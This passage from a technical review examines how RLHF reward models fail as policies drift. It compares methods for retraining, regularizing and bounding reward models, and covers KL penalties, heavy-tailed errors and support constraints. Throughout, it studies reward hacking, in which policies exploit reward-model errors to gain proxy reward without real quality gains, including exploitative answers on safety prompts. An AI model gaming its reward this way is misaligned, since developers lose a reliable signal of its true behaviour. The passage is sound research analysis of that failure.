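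With these numbers, however, the corrected reward is the true reward, and if that were available during training, nobody would need a reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a "lookahead" version that estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If that update shrank an answer's lead over another, the reward model was probably overconfident about it, so the policy gets less reward for it. This version doesn't use the true preferences to choose answers, but the reward model still needs labels for its training.

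The exact term favors any answer whose label would raise the policy's future scores, whether by correcting an underestimate or by misleading the reward model about other answers. The simplification saves computation and also removes the incentive to mislead, because it counts only an answer's effect on its own score.

The researchers tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the FPO term. The reward model updated only its final scoring layer. A larger language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods. These are the results against standard iterated RLHF:

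| Version of FPO | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Only the lookahead result is relevant to practice, and the effect is small. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate to 52.5%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.029 in a one-sided test), but the test accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Each method was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

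The 63.2% is also hard to interpret because the experiment made an answer's true value depend on how probable it was under a frozen copy of the policy's starting model. FPO with access to these values therefore favored answers that were likely under the starting model, much as a KL penalty would, while standard training in this comparison used only the reward model's score. Some of FPO's advantage may have come from keeping the policy close to where it began.

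### Why the two studies reach different results

Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining helps, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it can fail badly. Further experiments in the Gauthier paper explain most of the difference. The policy in these experiments chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the true reward has a single peak. The reward model, a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, learns from the 50 most recent labeled points. Five new points arrive at each of 4,000 steps.

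Standard iterated training ended far from the peak. Either widening the hidden layers to 256 units or training the small network on every point labeled so far (20,000 by the end) largely fixed this. Increasing the memory from 50 points to 500 didn't reliably help, though 500 points still cover only the last 100 steps.

Both fixes fit the results of Wolf and colleagues, which improved with larger reward models and with pooled data. In the length example, a second parameter and data from both short and long answers would stop the swinging. The language experiment with FPO used neither fix. Its reward model could change only its last layer and trained on each label just once, which makes alignment collapse especially likely.

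The danger is therefore greatest when developers save money by updating only a small part of the reward model on recent answers. It should be smaller with Bai and colleagues' procedure, which trains a large reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. No experiment has tested this directly at that scale, and the capacity a reward model needs depends on how complicated people's preferences are.

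### Reweighting the old comparisons

Without fresh labels, an update has to get more out of the existing comparisons or let a model supply new ones. (The corrected pairs made with a corrector belong to the second group.)

Ackermann and colleagues take the first route with importance weighting, as in their small simulation. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with a weight for each pair:

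w = [π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x)] / [π_ref(y⁺|x) π_ref(y⁻|x)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to write the preferred answer, and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets six times the weight. With enough data, this gives the same reward model as new labels on the current policy's answers would. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so the researchers retrain it after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also start measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the reference policy, because the new reward model should be accurate near that policy.

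The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With three stages of the new method, the win rate rose to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Policies with up to 6.9 billion parameters also improved. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgments, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

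The method changes several things at once, however, and a separate experiment with one run per version shows how much each contributes:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL penalty alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, without any change to the reward model. The remaining 4.2 points aren't much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the full method in the main experiment.

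The weights were also almost uniform. Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power 0.001, so a pair a million times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy counted only about 1.4% more. They had good reason to flatten the weights, because full weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate the training. In the earlier example, half the policy's answers come from a group that makes up 1% of the reference policy's. If the answers are independent, the average squared weight of a pair is 25.25², or about 638. The usual rule of thumb is to divide the number of examples by this average, which makes 90,000 comparisons equivalent to only about 140. Flattening the weights avoids that loss but also removes most of the intended correction.

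If the weights caused the improvement, stronger ones might be expected to change the results in a consistent direction. In another set of single two-stage runs, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no visible trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The improvement may instead come from retraining the reward model, because a new one makes slightly different errors and the policy can no longer exploit the old one's particular mistakes. Running the same schedule with every weight set to 1 would test this. The published ablation instead keeps the first reward model, so it supports the training schedule more strongly than the weighting.

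Even perfect weighting couldn't reveal what people think of answers unlike any in the old comparisons.

### Widening the gaps between scores

Dou and colleagues noticed that after PPO training, their reward model gave nearly the same score to different answers to a prompt. Their method, MetaRM, uses the policy's new answers to restore the differences without labeling them. Each training step has three parts:

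1. Adjust the reward model's parameters temporarily so that its scores for several new answers to the same prompt move further apart.
2. Calculate the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the old comparisons with the adjusted parameters.
3. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original parameters.

This gives more weight to old comparisons that help the reward model tell the new answers apart. But the temporary adjustment depends only on the size of the gap between two answers' scores, not on which answer is better. If the reward model scores the worse of two new answers slightly higher, widening the gap makes the error larger, and only the old comparisons can push the scores in the right direction. A wider spread of scores is therefore not evidence that the reward model is more accurate.

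In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 compared each round's policy with the reference policy on 100 prompts about helpfulness. The trained policy won 39 comparisons in the first round, 62 in the second, 73 in the third and 67 in the fourth. For summaries, wins peaked at 78 in the fourth round and fell to 72 in the fifth. Human evaluators gave similar results. With so few prompts, the final declines could be due to chance, but the gains had stopped.

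MetaRM's best round also beat ordinary PPO on helpfulness, with 65 wins, 5 losses and 30 ties. But MetaRM's policy had several rounds of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model. The reward model kept its accuracy on the original validation data, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy on labeled answers from the later policies, which the method is meant to improve.

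### Letting models supply the labels

Lang and colleagues use a method called Reward Learning on Policy to create new preference pairs from the policy's own answers. They first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. The policy then generates ten answers to each prompt, and a smaller language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half the answers, the method labels the highest-scoring answer in that group as better than a random answer from the other groups. They then retrain the reward model on these pairs together with the human comparisons, and train a new policy against it.

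The method assumes that the most common answer is usually the best. This is reasonable for a question about synonyms of "tenacious", where seven of ten answers agreed. The assumption helps little when many different answers are good, and the method discards most such prompts. For a request to describe the life and reign of King Charles II, no two of the ten answers fell into the same group. Such prompts are common in RLHF, so the reward model gets no new pairs for much of what it has to score.

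The synthetic labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators 59% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. The original reward model agreed with the annotators 56% of the time when it chose between two of the policy's answers, which suggests that it was close to collapse on those answers. Noise in the simulated annotators may explain part of the disagreement.

For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the simulated win rate rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2%, and the win rate with human judges rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. The PPO figures came from the earlier AlpacaFarm experiments, not a new run. With 805 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the gain with human judges could easily be due to chance. The preferred answers in the synthetic pairs were longer on average, at 510 characters against 449, which could have led the reward model to score longer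 answers higher.

Lang and colleagues also tried an alternative without synthetic labels. It trains the reward model to represent two answers to the same prompt similarly, so that superficial differences don't affect the score. This raised the human win rate to 56.5%. But the training also pushes the model to represent good and bad answers similarly, which makes it harder to score them differently.

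Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the version of Reward Learning on Policy that uses synthetic labels, and it beat PPO in only one of four comparisons. On summaries, their 1-billion-parameter policy had an average win rate of 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, and the results varied widely between runs. They didn't have access to the original code, so differences in implementation may partly explain the poor results.

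Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors the policy computes while processing a prompt and answer. They found these vectors tend to be more similar for answers with the same preference label than for answers with different labels. Their method, R2M, adds a small module that combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the answer. After each policy update, R2M trains only this module and the final scoring layer, which keeps the amount of computation low.

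The labels for these updates come from the reward model itself. For each prompt, it labels the policy's highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the loss pushes the scores of the answers to each prompt further apart. This method risks reinforcing the reward model's mistakes, because the highest-scoring answer is likely to be one whose score is too high (the winner's curse).

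On summarization, a policy trained with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO, had a win rate of 75.3%. When the scoring layer also trained on the reward model's own labels, but without the hidden states, the win rate fell to 66.9%. With the full R2M method, which uses the hidden states, it rose to 81.6%. On conversations, self-labeling without the hidden states helped a little, and adding them helped more. Replacing them with random noise made the policy worse than ordinary RLOO on that task, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information about quality.

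R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, depending on the policy. This is a surprisingly large gain for a method that adds no human labels, but the conversation policies had trained on prompts from the same dataset, and the test pairs weren't new answers from the trained policies. The result shows that the reward model improved on fairly familiar material, but not that it stayed accurate as the policy's answers moved away from that material.

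## Can a reward model be built to generalize better?

A reward model that extrapolated well wouldn't need constant updating. Several changes to the model or its training raise accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, usually by a few percentage points and occasionally by ten or more. Most of these changes have also improved a trained policy, though sometimes compared with a weak baseline. None of the experiments shows a reward model that stays reliable on open-ended preferences however far the policy moves.

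### Preserving what the language model knows

The scoring layer that turns a language model into a reward model starts with random weights. Early in training, it sends misleading gradients into the rest of the network and can damage what the network learned from ordinary text. Earlier work on fine-tuning found that this kind of damage lowers accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the old word-predicting layer next to the new scoring layer. Both layers read the same hidden states. For each preference pair, training works like this:

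1. The scoring layer scores both answers, which gives the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
2. The word-predicting layer gives the probability π(y⁺|x) of the preferred answer, and the text loss is −log σ(β log π(y⁺|x)).
3. The whole network updates on (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text loss.

The text loss keeps the hidden states useful for writing good answers while the scoring layer learns to rank them.

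The idea came from imagining an adversarial policy that optimizes against the reward model while the reward model is still learning. The adversary's best response is given by the exponential formula for a KL-penalized policy. Substituting this formula into the problem leaves the reward loss plus two text losses, one of which decreases as preferred answers become more probable. But the formula links the policy to the reward, and the practical method removes that link by using separate output layers. The derivation therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it resists an adversary.

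The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2B. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are the unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Pairs | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| With text loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| With text loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

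With a tenth of the data, the regularized model beat the ordinary one on both unfamiliar datasets, although it was slightly less accurate on familiar pairs. The advantage shrinks as data grows. On RewardBench, a regularized model built on Mistral 7B scored 10.1 points higher than an ordinarily trained one with 40,000 pairs and 3.2 points higher with 400,000.

Yang and colleagues also tested policies, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and reward models trained on 20,000 of its labels. At n = 405, best-of-n with the regularized Mistral model reached a gold score of about 1.5, against 0.5 for the ordinary one. With PPO, the gold score soon started falling under the ordinary reward models but kept rising under the regularized ones throughout the experiment, which lasted one pass through the data. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random didn't remove the advantage.

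The prompts all came from one dataset, so the experiment tests a shift in responses but not in prompts. The gold model was also a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, so it may share errors with the Mistral reward models.

### Keeping scores from drifting

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, blame a different change in the hidden states. A reward model's score is the product of the scoring layer's weights W and the hidden state h, which can be written as

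r = ‖W‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the two vectors. In their models ‖W‖ stays close to 1 throughout training, so the network widens the gap between two answers mainly by changing the hidden states. They argue that ‖h‖ then varies too much, which makes the model overconfident and its scores unreliable on new inputs.

Their remedy adds λ × (average score in the batch)² to the Bradley-Terry loss. They describe it as a restraint on extreme scores, but it restrains them only indirectly. For example, a batch containing only the scores 10 and −10 averages zero and incurs no penalty. Over random batches of B pairs, the expected squared average is μ² + v/B, where μ and v are the mean and variance of the pairs' midpoints (the average of the two scores in each pair). The penalty therefore discourages some prompts from getting much higher scores overall than others, which Bradley-Terry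 training does not. It puts no direct limit on the gap within a pair. The penalty did reduce the variation in ‖h‖, but the stated mechanism doesn't fully explain why.

The tests separate the two kinds of shift. Hong and colleagues trained on answers from 17 language models, then tested on new prompts, first with answers from the same models and then with answers from four others. An ordinary reward model's rank correlation with the gold model (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the answers also came from new models. If there are no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell from about 85% to 79%. The penalized models agreed best with the gold model in every test, and their lead grew with model size. A loss that pushed scores further apart did worse than ordinary training, as the theory predicts. A loss that normalized away the scores' size also did worse, which suggests that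 some of the variation is useful.

On real preference data, the benefit is harder to see. These are results on RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle differences between answers, for 8-billion-parameter models:

| Penalty λ | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty reduced errors on hard pairs but increased errors on easy ones. That may be a good trade, since the benchmark paper found that accuracy on hard pairs better predicts policy quality.

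In the gold-model simulation, a policy trained against the penalized reward model kept improving for five passes through the prompts, while one trained against the ordinary model stopped improving halfway through. With real data, the penalized model raised a small policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 9.0%. The paper's headline reports this 0.6-point difference as a relative gain of 7%. More strikingly, the answers were 39% shorter for about the same quality.

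### Discarding detail that doesn't predict preferences

*InfoRM* (2024) makes the reward model pay for the information it uses. An encoder turns each prompt and answer into a short vector s of random numbers with a learned mean and variance, and a small network g computes the score from s. The loss is

−log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) + β × (KL cost of s⁺ + KL cost of s⁻).

The KL term measures how far the distribution of s is from a standard normal distribution, which would carry no information about the answer. A component of s with mean 2 and variance 1 adds 2 nats to this term. Training keeps that component only if it improves the preference prediction by more than 2β. This design is called an information bottleneck.

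An information bottleneck can reduce overfitting by removing details unrelated to the labels. But training does not push it to remove shortcuts such as length, because they predict the labels in the training data. Length also takes little information to encode. This may explain the modest gains in the original tests, where accuracy rose from 65.4% to 66.6% on AlpacaEval and from 40.6% to 46.9% on TruthfulQA.

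*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four unfamiliar benchmarks. The bottleneck raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.2 points (2.0 on average). Accuracy on familiar data mostly stayed the same.

They also trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The results depend heavily on the baseline. For Llama 3 8B on two unfamiliar sets of prompts, the policy trained with the bottleneck and no KL penalty did as follows against policies trained with an ordinary reward model:

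| Prompts | Ordinary, no KL penalty | Ordinary, with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaFarm) | 46.7% wins, 16.2% losses | 56.4% wins, 10.6% losses |
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 70.1% wins, 7.5% losses | 24.0% wins, 27.1% losses |

The bottleneck's advantage on safety prompts, where its result was 70%, disappears when the ordinary reward model is combined with the KL penalty that nearly everyone uses. On general requests, the bottleneck still does clearly better.

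Miao and colleagues found that the policy still exploited the new reward model on harmlessness prompts late in training. The answers GPT-4 identified as exploitative had unusual values of s. Penalizing the distance between an answer's s and those of the reference policy's answers improved the safety result against the KL-penalized baseline to 41.5% wins and 17.5% losses. That extra gain comes from restricting the policy, not from a more accurate reward model.

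### Adding pairs that break the shortcuts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, try to break shortcuts such as length without having to list them. They reuse the existing data as follows:

1. For each prompt, keep its preferred and rejected answers, and borrow the two answers from each of two other randomly chosen prompts.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own answers with each borrowed one, and label the prompt's own answer as better. This gives eight new pairs.
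3. Pair the four borrowed answers with each other and label them as ties, because none of them addresses the prompt. This gives six more.
4. Train an ordinary reward model, run it on half of the new pairs, and keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2.
5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the ones kept.

In the eight pairs from step 2, before filtering, formerly preferred and formerly rejected answers win equally often, so a cue such as bold type or length no longer predicts the winner. Liu and colleagues argue formally that the added pairs remove the cue's influence on the label. But a reward model could rank all 14 pairs correctly by checking whether each answer fits the prompt, and still choose the longer answer whenever both fit. A policy's answers nearly always fit the prompt, so this preference for length would affect nearly every comparison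 between them. Whether training produces such a reward model is an empirical question.

To test the method, the researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data, then randomly inserted the same phrase into some of a language model's answers. Best-of-n chose answers with the phrase less often when it used the new reward model than when it used the ordinary one. The method also raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose by 14.0 points, while accuracy on reasoning fell by 4.0.

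They then trained policies with DPO on pairs labeled by each reward model. AlpacaEval 2 compares the policies' answers with GPT-4's, and its adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. ODIN, an earlier method, separates only length from quality.

| Reward model | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
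| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

RRM raised the policy's adjusted rate by 19.0 points, but ODIN raised it by 14.8 and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, at 8.39 against 8.31. Most of RRM's benefit may therefore come from fixing one well-known shortcut, so the 19.0-point gain is weaker evidence for removing unknown shortcuts than it first appears.

Crome, the method of Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, has a language model name the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. Each rewrite forms a preference pair with its original. Other pairs put two answers under an unrelated question and count as ties. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, a tie adds

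−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

to the loss, which is smallest when the scores are equal.

The rewrites partly close RRM's loophole, because both answers address the question and differ mainly in quality. Making some answers worse is important because, if the language model only improved answers, its style would become a new cue for the better answer.

On Gemma-2-9B, Crome raised RewardBench accuracy to 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM. When a weaker language model wrote the examples, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench but 17 points lower, 67.9%, on reWordBench's superficially edited pairs. It still did better on those pairs than RRM (64.7%) and ordinary training (60.0%).

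Srivastava and colleagues mainly used best-of-n to test the effect on a policy's output. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice among 32 answers 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice 21.9% of the time; the rest were ties. In their main experiments, they didn't train a policy against Crome, and doing so would have moved the policy's answers further from the data.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for adversarial samples on which a reward model fails and adds them to its training data. It reports that the resulting models are harder to exploit and give better results in RLHF. Methods of this kind can repair only weaknesses similar to those the search finds, and training a policy against the reward model may expose others.

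### Scoring an answer by rewriting it

A single score can't indicate which part of an answer is wrong. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, train the reward model to write text. Its loss on a preference pair is

−log P(y⁺ | x, y⁻) − log P(y⁺ | x, y⁺).

The first term teaches the model to turn the rejected answer into the preferred one, and the second teaches it to leave a good answer unchanged. This is close to training a corrector, but the rewrite is used only to score the policy's answer. Each token in the answer gets 1 point until the answer and the rewrite first differ. From there on, a token gets −1 if the model would have written a different token there and 0 otherwise.

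Suppose the policy writes "The capital is Auckland." and the model's rewrite is "The capital is Wellington." If each word and the full stop count as tokens, the first three tokens get 1 point each, "Auckland" gets −1 and the full stop gets 0. The policy learns which word was wrong. But the scheme can also punish harmless differences in wording. If the model would rephrase a good answer from its first word, that answer earns no positive points.

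The OOD test used prompt shift. Zhou and colleagues trained the reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, then used them to train policies on news articles from the XSum dataset. GPT-4 judged the results against the reference policy:

| Policy | Ordinary reward model | Rewriting reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.7% | 75.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.6% | 74.2% |

This is a large gain in a trained policy's performance on unfamiliar prompts. The two reward models differ in how often they give feedback as well as in how they judge, but the more frequent feedback is probably not the main reason for the gain, at least for summaries. On the familiar Reddit prompts, adding up the token points into one reward for the whole answer worked about as well as giving them token by token. The experiment didn't directly measure either reward model's accuracy on news articles.

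### Judges that reason and judges that give probabilities

Generative reward models write out an assessment before giving a verdict. DeepSeek-GRM, for instance, writes its own principles and critiques several times and combines the results by voting. In principle, working through an answer should make a judge less dependent on surface cues. However, in the matched comparisons of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reasoning judges usually produced worse policies than judges that gave a verdict immediately.

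Developers have adopted generative reward models anyway. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that follows a written rubric, and the policy itself serves as that reward model. Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. The developers do not report whether the judges' scores are calibrated, so their use in leading models is not evidence that they score unfamiliar answers reliably.

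The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* writes nothing. A model with about 27 billion parameters reads a solution to a mathematics problem and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers ask twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in either order, and average the two probabilities to get p. The reward is then

r = σ(1.036 × log(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556).

They fitted the two constants on 1,024 labeled answers from other models. A raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71.

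This judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy over 100 steps of training. Its calibration error on the policy's own answers was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for a judge that used the same model without the special training. The policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Random rewards gave 72.8%, so the improvement came from the judge and not just from further training.

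Changing the prompts was enough to make the judge overconfident. The researchers had fitted the calibration constants on problems of mixed difficulty. When they trained only on problems the policy usually failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, while the policy's true accuracy was 0.17. In a separate test on programming tasks, where the judge couldn't run the code, only 74% of the answers it rated above 0.9 were correct.

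There are good reasons to doubt that the main result carries over to open-ended preferences. A judge 15 times the size of the policy can often work out the one right answer to a mathematics problem, but no amount of knowledge settles which of two short stories people will prefer. A judge could still be calibrated in the sense that 70% of people choose the answer it rates at 0.7, but checking this as the policy changes would take fresh human labels, whereas the mathematics experiment needed only the answer key. The judge was also less accurate than an ordinary reward model on preference benchmarks, scoring 89.1% against 95.1% on RM-Bench and 85.2% against 89.4% on RewardBench 2. Even for mathematics, the evidence comes from one small policy and a single run with each reward.

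### Would more data and larger models be enough?

Skywork-Reward-V2, the ordinary reward model, is the best evidence that more preference data helps. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its predecessor, which has the same Llama base, was trained on about 80,000 pairs and is the unpenalized model that scored 70.1% on RM-Bench in the tests by Hong and colleagues. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 95.1%, a much larger gain than any change to the loss has achieved. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity, because the newer data was also selected differently and the two papers may have scored the benchmark differently.

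The same model, though trained on 26 million pairs, did much less well on other kinds of benchmark. On JudgeBench it was 74.4% accurate, while the judge from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was 78.0% accurate. On judging whether a single answer was correct, the model scored 66.8% and the judge 73.5%. This last comparison is somewhat unfair, since Bradley-Terry scores for different prompts have no common zero.

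Smaller experiments give mixed evidence on whether scale makes the other remedies unnecessary. Yang and colleagues' text loss helped less with more data, but in Hong and colleagues' tests, the penalized models' lead grew as the models got larger. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* didn't train a policy against Skywork-Reward-V2, so its results don't show whether that reward model would stay accurate under optimization.

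## Can training avoid inputs the reward model cannot judge?

Training can avoid many inputs the reward model cannot judge, but the policy usually improves less as a result. Even with an imperfect reward model, developers can keep the policy near familiar answers, discount doubtful scores, send unfamiliar inputs to another judge, or choose the training prompts more carefully. Keeping the policy near familiar answers helps with response shift but does almost nothing about prompt shift, which is easier to prevent than to correct.

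### Keeping the policy close

The KL penalty is the cheapest of these remedies. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive exactly what the best KL-penalized policy gains. With r for the reward model's score and r* for the true reward, the gain in true reward is

Cov(r*, w), where w = e^(r/β) / (average of e^(r/β)).

The covariance and the average are both taken over the reference policy's answers to a prompt. The weight w is the trained policy's probability of writing an answer divided by the reference policy's probability of writing it, so training helps only if better answers tend to get more weight.

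If the reward model's error is independent of true quality and the average of e^(error/β) is finite, the error cancels out of the formula. The policy then gains as much true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, although it moves further from the reference policy. Errors that favor bad answers reduce that gain, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the shortfall grows exponentially with the size of these errors and with 1/β.

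A larger β limits this damage but also reduces the benefit of correct scores. If true quality is normally distributed with variance σ² and the errors are independent, the gain in quality is σ²/β, so doubling β halves the gain.

Because the formula uses only the reference policy's answers, developers could judge a sample of those answers and reweight them to test different penalties before training. But the sample might miss rare errors. If the reward model badly overscores 1% of answers, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

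Gao and colleagues found that early stopping works much like a KL penalty, and both leave open the question of where to stop. One method, constrained PPO, holds the proxy reward below a threshold found by experiment. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. The proxy reward stayed near the threshold while the gold reward kept changing, so the proxy reward alone was a poor signal of when to stop.

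*Nemotron-Cascade* instead uses outside benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint before training collapses. The table shows results with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to difficult requests, and the style-controlled score is meant to remove the effect of length and formatting.

| Training | Best step | Arena-Hard | Style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
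| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Also counting every answer equally, whatever its length | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Also limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

All three runs used a KL penalty, so the penalty alone didn't keep training stable for long. The last change raised the plain score but lowered the style-controlled one, which suggests that part of the final improvement was in style. In a separate experiment with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training was stable without any of these measures, and the style-controlled score was about the same without them (89.4) as with them (89.1).

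### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while true quality is no better than before training.

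For example, suppose the reward model overrates one in t³ of the reference policy's answers by more than t points. Then one in a billion answers is overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.15 nats. A policy that writes answers overrated by more than a million points once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The other answers are unchanged, so the average true quality barely changes. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the first policy's divergence would be about 5,000 nats.

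The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many answers, so the reward errors on them are bounded. These errors can still behave like a heavy tail in practice if the largest ones are extreme enough and common enough in the reference policy's answers.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in two open reward models. Scores were roughly normally distributed for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on random text and for the 7-billion-parameter Starling model on 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that Starling would overrate. Training a model to write the highest-scoring example 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.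 The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out worse examples, and other reward models may behave differently.

Bounded rewards, like those in the last row of the Nemotron-Cascade table, prevent this failure because no single answer can earn an enormous reward. However, they also weaken the training signal that separates an exceptional answer from a very good one. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its rewards were capped.

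A KL penalty can fail even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. The same paper's theorem that true quality can rise without limit as the penalty shrinks also requires the error to be independent of quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes large errors on answers within 1 point of average but none on the rest. Suppose also that these errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Nearly all the very highest scores still go to overrated middling answers, so extreme optimization can't raise quality by more than about 1 point. Kwa and colleagues think this general kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed.

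### Staying within the preference data

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, but the reward model is most reliable near its own training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reference policy's outputs often differ from that data, because the answers in a preference dataset usually come from other models. The penalty can therefore keep the policy close to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, or away from outputs that the reward model scores reliably.

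Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), from Dai and colleagues, adds a second output layer to the reward model and trains it to predict each next token in the preference data. A token is "supported" if it has some probability of appearing there after the text so far. PPO normally estimates the future reward, or value, from each partial answer. BSPO gives the lowest possible value to any step that adds an unsupported token and leaves the other values unchanged, so it doesn't limit how far the policy can move among supported answers.

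Dai and colleagues tested whether support predicts accuracy by pairing answers written during training with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the answers were supported. When they were unsupported, agreement was 58.1%, which is close to collapse. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, so other changes in the answers may explain some of this gap.

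In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward kept rising under BSPO with all three sizes of reward model tested, from 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. Most runs with a KL penalty, constrained PPO or an ensemble of reward models overoptimized. BSPO also stayed stable at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to decline.

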